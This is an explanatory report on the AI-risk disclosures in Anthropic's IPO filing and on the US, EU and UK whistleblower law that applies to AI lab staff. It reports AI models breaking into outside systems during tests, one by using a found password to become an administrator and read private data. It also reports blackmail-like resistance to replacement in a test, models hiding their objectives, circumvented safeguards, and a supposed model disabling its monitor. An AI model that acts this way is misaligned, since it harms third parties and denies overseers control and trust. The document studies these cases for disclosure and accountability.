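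Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the 2012 IPO filing of Meta, then called Facebook. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* notes that Anthropic's list of risks grew between the draft and public versions of its filing.

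### Existential risk

Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage, according to which the danger would be greatest if someone misused such systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company also said it tries to reduce these risks but "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had published a similarly worded parody of the risk factors an AI lab would need, which began by offering no guarantee against the collapse of civilisation.

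Mills calls these the most extreme risk factors in the history of stock market listings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came to nearly the opposite view after a close reading of the S-1. He concluded that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, does credit the company with a relatively strong safety culture, though not a strong enough one.

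Both judgements can be right, because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with its own record. In the passage ABC News quotes, Anthropic reports that people have raised the concern, but does not say how far it shares that concern or give a probability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A 10% chance of losing the entire company would be material on almost any reading of the Supreme Court's test, and disclosing that figure would give investors far more information than "no assurance" does.

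### What has happened and what might

Anthropic mixes warnings about the future with statements about things that have already happened. Investors learn much more from the statements about past events but can easily miss them among the warnings, so the table separates the two. Its sources are the accounts above, NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

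| Subject | Stated as having happened | Stated as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outside systems | Four models entered real third-party systems during security tests | Agents delete data, break into systems or make payments before anyone can intervene |
| Shutdown and manipulation | AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways "resembling blackmail", including attempts to resist shutdown | The consequences grow more severe as models gain autonomy |
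| Safeguards | Users or models have circumvented some of them, and models have become better at concealing their objectives | Anthropic becomes less able to measure whether its models are aligned |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | The best models have shown abilities that could help people develop weapons; a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 targets in 2025 | Attackers get past the safeguards and cause greater harm, for example in biology |
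| AI-built AI | Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research | A misaligned model introduces flaws into its successors |
| Pauses | Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month | Further pauses delay revenue and let competitors get ahead |

The break-ins are the most concrete item. NDTV reports that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and that an error in tests with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One early model, given an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of someone else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read a person's private data. By its own account, Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

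Anthropic presents using AI to build AI as both dangerous and necessary. CBS News reports that the company warned its models might pass their flaws on to later models in ways that are hard to detect, and that progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new models. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making this process, often called recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan, because Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors therefore cannot expect the company to do more than manage the risk.

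Anthropic also told investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any one insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. If that is right, the victims would bear much of the cost.

Some of the risk comes from Anthropic's own statements about safety. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on Politico, the company listed investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions affecting its staff as possible results of its public positions. Part of this had already happened. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War (the Pentagon) then labelled the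 company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Other developers may conclude that they would face less risk if they said less about safety.

### What other companies have told investors

If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to go so far, then SpaceX's prospectus did not discuss extinction in similar terms, even though it covered xAI. The large technology companies have described much more ordinary risks from AI. The next table shows the main ones that three of them listed in annual reports covering 2024.

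| Company | Main dangers from AI |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | Unintended uses or effects of its AI tools that harm human rights, privacy or employment |
| Microsoft | Flawed algorithms, biased data, and offensive or illegal output; poor practices that harm individuals, customers or society |
| Meta | Harmful or illegal content, misinformation, bias, copyright infringement, and privacy and cybersecurity failures |

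None of the three warned investors about human extinction or about models that resist being shut down. These reports came out before the agent incidents of 2026, so they do not reliably show what the companies would have to disclose now.

The contrast has other causes besides candour. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so only a very large AI failure would matter to the value of the whole company, whereas AI is Anthropic's entire business. Companies also face stricter liability for registration statements, so they have a stronger reason to list everything when they first sell shares than in later annual reports.

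OpenAI does not appear to have published a registration statement by early December 2026, and it has postponed its listing to 2027. It has therefore not yet had to describe its agent incidents, which are the best documented of any developer's, to public investors under securities law. Even its financial results for 2025 became public only through the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, notes that the journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them.

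### The prospectus and Anthropic's safety documents

Most of the alarming facts in Anthropic's S-1 were already public, and the company had often given more detail elsewhere. NDTV's syndicated report called the four break-ins "previously undisclosed", but Anthropic had announced three in July and another in September. In August it had also announced that it was responding by suspending some cybersecurity tests and riskier forms of training, and it repeated this in the S-1.

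Anthropic had published the blackmail result well over a year earlier, in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In the test, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that the engineer was having an affair. In one version, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic also disclosed in the system card that the scenario was fictional and left the model few options. The phrase "behavior resembling blackmail" omits both the rate and these circumstances, so an investor might imagine something more or less serious.

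The system card is also the better source on weapons. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons. The company wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. That threshold determines which precautions Anthropic takes.

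The S-1 passage that Nolan quotes also describes AI-written code only as "a large and growing share", although Anthropic had already reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026.

Anthropic told investors in its risk factors that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for a new frontier model. NDTV reports that the company did this to better protect model weights and other intellectual property from theft. The delay seems not to have been public before. None of the state reporting laws requires a developer to announce that it has postponed training because its security is not good enough, and developers publish a system card only when they release a finished model. Securities law led Anthropic to disclose the delay because a delay costs money.

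The prospectus also covers the consequences for the company better than a system card does. A system card describes how a model behaved in a test, but usually not whether the company could insure itself against the result or which contracts it might lose. The S-1 is more useful for judging whether Anthropic can be cautious and still succeed commercially, because in it the company admits that its success depends on having the best models and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

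Investors would learn almost nothing from the S-1 about the example finding, in which an internal model switched off its monitor. Anthropic says in it that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". That sentence would be true if the event had happened at Anthropic once or a hundred times. It would also be true if the event had never happened, as long as some other safeguard had been circumvented.

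### Does liability make the warnings more reliable?

The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that the S-1 deserves more trust than Anthropic's earlier warnings because the company can be liable for what its risk factors tell people deciding whether to buy its shares. The website says that talking about existential risk had little downside for the company for five years and helped its brand. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist quoted by Boston 25 News, argues more broadly for compulsory disclosure because it forces companies to set out risks clearly for prospective investors.

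However, Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks. Warnings also protect the companies that make them. In 1995, Congress gave companies' predictions special legal protection but excluded initial public offerings. Courts have developed a similar defence for predictions that come with specific cautions, and companies going public can use it.

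Research on annual reports supports some of this scepticism. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, a 2025 study by Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, analysed more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed with the SEC across five years. The share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks, and many disclosures were generic or gave no detail on how the company was reducing the risk. The sample covers the whole economy, so most of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models.

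Some risk factors are still useful to investors. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), by Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, measured how often companies named particular people, places, organisations, dates and sums in their risk factors. Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors were more specific, which suggests that investors read these sections when they are informative.

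An investor can sue a company that hides a break-in or claims that its safeguards have never failed, but hardly anyone sues a company for warning too much. The threat of a lawsuit therefore makes Anthropic's statements about past events more trustworthy. It probably also explains the careful "have been" in Anthropic's sentence about safeguards, given how courts in California treat warnings about risks that have already materialised. But it does little to make warnings about the future accurate. A company can add another "could" at almost no risk to itself, so the inclusion of a danger on the list is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is.

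Restrictions on publicity during an offering also discouraged Anthropic from explaining its prospectus. When a Los Angeles Times columnist asked about the document, the company cited the restrictions and declined to comment. While they applied, readers had to consult older documents to learn what "resembling blackmail" meant.

### After the listing

On 30 November, less than two weeks after the debut, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the aim was to improve the security of the company's model weights and the alignment of its models. It is unclear whether this extended the delay described in the S-1 or was a separate, additional delay. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and the company was moving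 more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

Anthropic had warned in its S-1 that pauses might hurt its business. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because traders may have been buying on weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company has not confirmed this, and some experts doubt it. The rise does count against the assumption that public shareholders will punish any delay made for safety. Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too, and a six-week delay is only a small exception.

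No court appears to have ruled on a shareholder suit over a frontier developer's statements about the safety of its models. The closest precedents involve cars, such as a 2024 case in which a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Tesla had misled shareholders about its driver-assistance software. The SEC's comments on Anthropic's drafts may show whether SEC staff questioned any of the safety claims. Those comments were probably not yet available in early December, because the agency normally waits at least 20 business days after an offering takes effect before it publishes such letters.

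Anthropic's shareholders can do little in response to safety information except sell their shares. Mowshowitz explains that the founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. If Anthropic disclosed in a future filing that its agents had repeatedly disabled their monitors, public investors could push down the share price, but they could not outvote the people who decide whether to keep running the agents.

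## What confidentiality agreements can and cannot forbid

Employees at an AI lab often know things about its models that investors and regulators don't, and almost all of them have signed contracts to keep those things secret. American law makes exceptions to such contracts, mainly for people who report suspected lawbreaking to the government in confidence. None of the exceptions clearly lets an employee give an unpublished test result to a newspaper.

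### What employees sign

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, prohibits an employee from sharing the company's non-public information. Employees usually sign one when they start work, and it normally continues after they leave. At an AI lab, it would cover unpublished test results, incident logs, model weights and training methods. It does not cover public facts or the employee's opinions, unless stating an opinion would reveal confidential information.

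A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and relies only on public facts. A former employee who has signed one may not write that the company is reckless, although a confidentiality agreement alone would not forbid this.

Under an invention assignment agreement, the company owns what employees create in their work. An engineer who wrote the test that exposed a dangerous capability therefore does not own that test and cannot take a copy to the next job. California does not let employers claim inventions that employees make on their own time without company equipment or secrets, unless the invention relates to the company's business or results from their work for the company.

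Labs also pay staff partly in equity (shares or similar rights), which "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to earn it. People who leave normally lose the unvested part and keep the rest, but the terms may restrict when they can sell. Current and former staff of a private company often depend on sales that the company organises, which gives it some power over people who have left.

### What a company can do about a breach

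The simplest response is to dismiss the employee, as OpenAI says it did with the three safety researchers in October 2026. In California, as in most states, an employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, so it does not have to prove a breach in court first.

A company can also sue for breach of contract, but it may struggle to prove a financial loss if the disclosure only embarrassed it. It may have more success asking a court to order the person to stop, or suing over trade secrets. Many employment contracts require disputes to go to private arbitration, so outsiders may never hear of a claim.

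Bullock and Arnold note that fear of a lawsuit can discourage a whistleblower even if the lawsuit would fail. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, had always been prepared to lose her job, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different".

### OpenAI's exit agreements

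Until May 2024, OpenAI also used equity to keep former employees quiet. That month Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms of its exit agreement. In a passage that Willison quoted, she wrote that the agreement banned departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Anyone who refused to sign or later violated it could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

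In an ordinary severance deal, a company offers a departing employee extra money in return for promises. OpenAI was instead threatening to take away pay that people had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put his vested equity at nearly $2 million, and he has said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Within days of Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, but Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

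#### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo was one of the 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter that June. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI did not give their names. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold vested pay to punish such criticism.
2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
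3. It will let them raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

A company could accept the first three and still enforce an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The fourth requires much more, because an employee might decide that the other processes had failed even though managers had looked into the concern and simply disagreed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should start there.

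#### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the financial awards Congress created for whistleblowers. They also alleged that the agreements made no exception for reports of securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

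The SEC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint by early December 2026. It does not normally confirm or deny investigations, so its silence does not mean it cleared OpenAI.

### The right to talk to the SEC

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC (2011) adopted after Congress strengthened protection for financial whistleblowers. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It makes an exception for certain information from a company's dealings with its lawyers. A further provision lets SEC staff talk directly to an employee who approached them first, without asking the company's lawyers (FindLaw, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*).

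The rule begins "No person may", so it is not limited to companies with listed shares. The lawyer Bishop remarks in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that it could seemingly apply to anyone. In 2023 the SEC used the rule against Monolith Resources, a private energy company, which paid $225,000 because its separation agreements had made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

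A company can break the rule without silencing anyone. In the first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it might discipline them if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC did not know of anyone the warning had silenced. KBR paid $130,000, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*. That law firm represented the KBR whistleblower, and one of its partners later represented the OpenAI complainants.

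Such penalties are tiny for a frontier developer, and employees generally can't sue under the rule themselves. The rule also protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. An employee may tell the SEC that the company lied to investors about its safeguards, but the rule gives no right to tell a newspaper the same thing, or to tell the SEC only that a model is dangerous.

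### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Employees who wrongly disclose one can face lawsuits and even criminal charges, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains.

Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (GovInfo) has given whistleblowers immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court documents filed under seal, including in a lawsuit over retaliation. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information. An employer that doesn't may lose its claim to punitive damages and legal fees from that employee.

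The employee need only suspect a violation, so the immunity applies even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. But there must be some law that the company may have broken, and with AI risks there often isn't one. The listed recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. They also do not appear to include foreign regulators, so an American employee who sent a trade secret to the EU's AI Office would take a legal risk.

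The immunity covers liability under trade secret law. On its face, it does not prevent a claim for breach of contract or stop a company from dismissing the employee. It may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued a manager who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but a federal court in Massachusetts let the case continue because it could not yet tell whether he met the conditions. An employee would be wise to see a lawyer before copying anything.

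### California's limits on gag clauses

Before SB 53 became law, LawAI considered section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at frontier labs. The section bars employers from adopting or enforcing policies that prevent employees from reporting suspected violations of law to a government agency or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. SB 53 also bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers.

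Another California law, the Silenced No More Act, took effect in 2022 and does not limit whom an employee may tell. It forbids employers to make a job, raise or bonus conditional on staff giving up their right to disclose "unlawful acts in the workplace". These include harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. A separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause must contain an exception for such disclosures, and the employer must give the departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer.

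Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace. It is unclear whether a breach of an AI safety law counts as an unlawful act "in the workplace". The California Legislature was mainly concerned with harassment and discrimination, but the law also covers "any other conduct" that an employee reasonably believes is unlawful, which could include a lab hiding a reportable incident.

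### Labour law and acting together

The National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. They may discuss these issues with each other, with officials and often with the press. The Act does not cover supervisors or managers, so it may exclude researchers who lead teams.

It helps employees least when their main concern is danger to the public. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The leaflets did not mention the dispute, and the Court treated them as disloyalty. By analogy, lab employees have a fairly strong claim to protection if they protest together that they have too few colleagues to monitor agents safely, but a much weaker one if they say only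 that their employer's next model might kill people.

This matters more now that staff have begun to organise. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that employees of several AI companies were using encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss how to raise awareness of the risks. One new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments".

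In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that an employer can break the law just by offering a severance agreement with sweeping confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board's majority has changed since then, and the board often reverses such rulings when that happens.

The table compares these limits on what a contract can forbid.

| Limit | Who may receive the information | What information it covers |
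|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | Possible securities violations |
| Trade secret immunity | US federal, state and local officials; a lawyer; a court, under seal | Trade secrets that an employee discloses only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Government agencies; people inside the company who can investigate | Suspected violations of law |
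| Silenced No More Act | Anyone | Unlawful acts in the workplace |
| National Labor Relations Act | Colleagues, unions, officials and often the public | Pay and working conditions, when employees act together |

### What the labs promise now

AI labs do not generally publish their employment contracts, so outsiders mostly rely on the companies' own descriptions of them. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It later published a policy on raising concerns, which recognises employees' right to report suspected violations to government agencies.

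Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce the clauses. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clause existed. A company can change a policy without its employees' consent, so this promise is a weaker guarantee than a term in their contracts.

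Google's clauses became public only in October 2026, when Liguori told the BBC that she was barred for life from criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, then posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for legally protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Some current staff in Britain found the same clause in their own contracts.

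On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. The clause also no longer binds new hires after their employment ends. Existing contracts remain unchanged, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that employees want the company to remove the clause from those too. Their request is reasonable, since an executive's promise gives them less certainty than a new contract would.

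British law already makes any contract term void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Such disclosures cover information that a worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, among other things. One Google employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and thought that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

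### What people may say when they resign

Several researchers resigned publicly in September 2026, and their statements show how much a person can say without revealing anything confidential. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Those statements are opinions. He came closer to revealing confidential information when he wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private, but the quoted passage names nobody and contains no technical information.

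Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. The headline called him a whistleblower, but he was warning about where competition might lead, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors.

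Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) about two weeks after leaving the team, when he was about to join METR. He supported his argument with links to published accounts of the summer's agent incidents and cited a former manager, Evan Hubinger, who had said publicly that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10%.

Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind for METR, wrote that there was "a terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). As evidence, he cited public reports of models hacking into companies and concealing their actions (The Free Press Journal, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*).

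An ordinary confidentiality agreement would allow nearly all of this. OpenAI's exit agreement of early 2024 would have barred a former employee from saying much of it about OpenAI, so the removal of such clauses has significantly widened what former employees may say.

Confidentiality agreements can forbid former employees from revealing findings that the company has not made public. Anyone may repeat that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI has said so. But a former employee who reveals that an unreleased model failed a particular test last month has disclosed confidential information, and adding "in my opinion" does not change that. Even "I resigned because of last month's results" might reveal too much if few people knew about the test.

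Some people who resign choose to reveal less than the law allows. Alex Turner, in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, says he never quotes anyone's private words without permission and describes private conversations only minimally. Otherwise, he discusses only his own actions, public information and official communications. He warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of the private conversations.

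Such resignations therefore show the public how worried some insiders are, but usually not whether those insiders have seen anything that outsiders have not. Benton proposed compulsory disclosure, including stricter reporting of near misses, because he thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

### The case for secrecy

Confidentiality agreements keep dangerous details from attackers, and they also protect a lab's investment. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights or methods by hiring the right employee. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research.

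These are strong arguments for keeping technical information out of public view, but they do not justify banning criticism, because an opinion does not help anyone copy a model. Nor do they justify blocking a confidential report to an official who can keep it secure. A lifelong non-disparagement clause suppresses accurate criticism as well as false accusations. A company might say it needs such clauses because it cannot always answer a former employee's accusations without revealing its secrets, but it can sue over false statements of fact.

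The harder case is an employee who has told the company and the authorities about a grave danger, but neither has acted. The fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter would let that person go public. The companies reasonably object that the employee may be mistaken and cannot take the information back. This objection is weaker if the employee reveals only that the danger exists and leaves out anything that would help someone exploit it. None of the American exceptions clearly distinguishes between revealing that a danger exists and revealing how to exploit it.

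### The example finding

Suppose an employee knows that an internal model switched off its monitor and wants to tell someone outside the company. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would cover that information. The fact that it happened may not be a trade secret, because rivals would gain little from knowing only that, but a log that shows how the monitor works probably is one.

If the employee suspects that the company broke SB 53, for instance by ignoring a promise in its safety framework, they could give the log to California's Attorney General in confidence and claim immunity under trade secret law. If the company had told investors that its monitoring never failed, Rule 21F-17 would bar it from using the contract to stop the employee from telling the SEC. Without a suspected violation, neither exception would apply.

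If a model disabled its monitor at an AI company, a confidentiality agreement would normally forbid an employee to tell METR or a newspaper about it without the company's permission. After resigning, the employee could write that AI companies should have to report every such case, but not that one had happened at their own lab.

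## Which employee disclosures the law protects

Even when a contract cannot stop an employee from speaking, the employer may fire them for it unless another law forbids that. Congress has mostly protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry or subject at a time. LawAI cites railway workers and food company staff as examples. Congress has passed no such law for AI, so lab employees depend on California's employment law, federal securities law and, if they work in Europe, the whistleblower laws of the EU and Britain. These laws differ in whom they protect, what those people may report and to whom, and what a court can do if the employer retaliates.

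### California's general whistleblower law

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) protects every employee in the state. Employees may report anything they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. They may report it to any government agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who is wrong about the violation is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

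The section also covers people who refuse to break the law and people whose employer only suspects them of reporting something. It applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so it can cover a safety researcher at an AI lab who is paid to find problems and tell managers about them.

The law generally doesn't cover independent contractors, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide from the employment law firm Work Lawyers. An employee who wins can get their job back, lost pay, damages for emotional distress, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages. The employer may also have to pay the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. That penalty would be tiny for a frontier developer, but a highly paid researcher's lost earnings could be substantial.

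The section does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. A lab could therefore claim that it fired an engineer for handing over a detailed log, not for reporting the violation it revealed. Federal immunity might protect the engineer from a trade secrets lawsuit but not from being fired. An employee is probably safer describing the violation first and letting officials ask for the log.

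### SB 53's protection for safety staff

SB 53 added further protection in 2026, which can apply even if nobody has broken a law. The California Legislature limited it to a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to LawAI, an earlier version would have protected employees and contractors at frontier companies more generally.

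A covered employee may report either of two things if they have reasonable cause to believe it:

- the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on reporting, publication and truthful statements.

The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 limits to certain listed kinds of disaster. LawAI gives the example of a model that is extremely good at helping terrorists build conventional explosives, which would have failed a similar test in the earlier version. It would fail under the final text too, because the list covers help with weapons only if they are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

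The report must go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services is not on this list, even though developers send their own incident reports there. Section 1102.5 protects a report to that office, because it is a government agency, if the employee suspects a violation of law, but a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law to the office may have no protection.

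SB 53's most useful remedy is a temporary order to stop retaliating, which a court can issue against the developer as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The order stays in force during an appeal. In deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether the retaliation would scare other employees out of speaking up. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees, but the fine of up to $1 million that enforces SB 53's reporting rules does not apply to retaliation.

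### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 806 protects employees of listed companies, and of those companies' contractors, who report suspected fraud against shareholders, a breach of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. They may tell a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and can take the case to federal court if the department has not decided it within 180 days of the complaint. The remedies include reinstatement, back pay and legal fees.

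The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money but protects only people who have reported to the SEC. It covers employees of private companies as well as listed ones, lets them sue directly in federal court and doubles their back pay. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reporting condition in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owned data centres, had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him. He had not told the SEC, so he could not use Dodd-Frank, and he had missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley.

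The decision gives employees a reason to contact the SEC before they tell their managers, or at the same time. This may be bad for safety, since a manager can often fix a faulty monitor faster than a securities regulator can.

Neither act protects a warning about danger unless the employee can connect it to something the company told investors, or should have told them.

### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

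The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019 and required member states to write it into national law. Until 2 August 2026, the directive could cover reports about AI only indirectly, for instance if a system breached data protection or product safety rules. Since then, under Article 87 of the AI Act, it has also applied to breaches of the Act itself.

The Directive protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and volunteers. It also protects people who help the whistleblower. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it. They may report a breach that has not happened yet, and they can go to the authorities without telling the company first.

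If the employer then harms the whistleblower, a court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Whistleblowers can seek compensation and temporary relief. They also have a defence against claims for violating confidentiality or disclosing trade secrets if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

These rights depend on national law and usually on where a person works. Someone at Mistral AI in Paris can clearly use them. An engineer working in San Francisco for an American company could send a report to Brussels, but would probably struggle to get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California.

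### British law

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees, agency staff and many contractors. They may report a danger to health and safety even if it breaks no law, and the Act sets no minimum number of casualties.

A worker can make the report to the employer, a lawyer or an official body the government has listed for the subject. Britain has no general AI safety regulator, so a lab employee would have to find a body whose work fits, such as the Health and Safety Executive for a danger to people at work. If the employer dismisses the worker for the report, an employment tribunal can award uncapped compensation. It can also order the employer to keep paying the worker until the hearing, if the worker applies within seven days.

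| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected violations of law | Any government agency; managers; colleagues who can investigate | Reinstatement, damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
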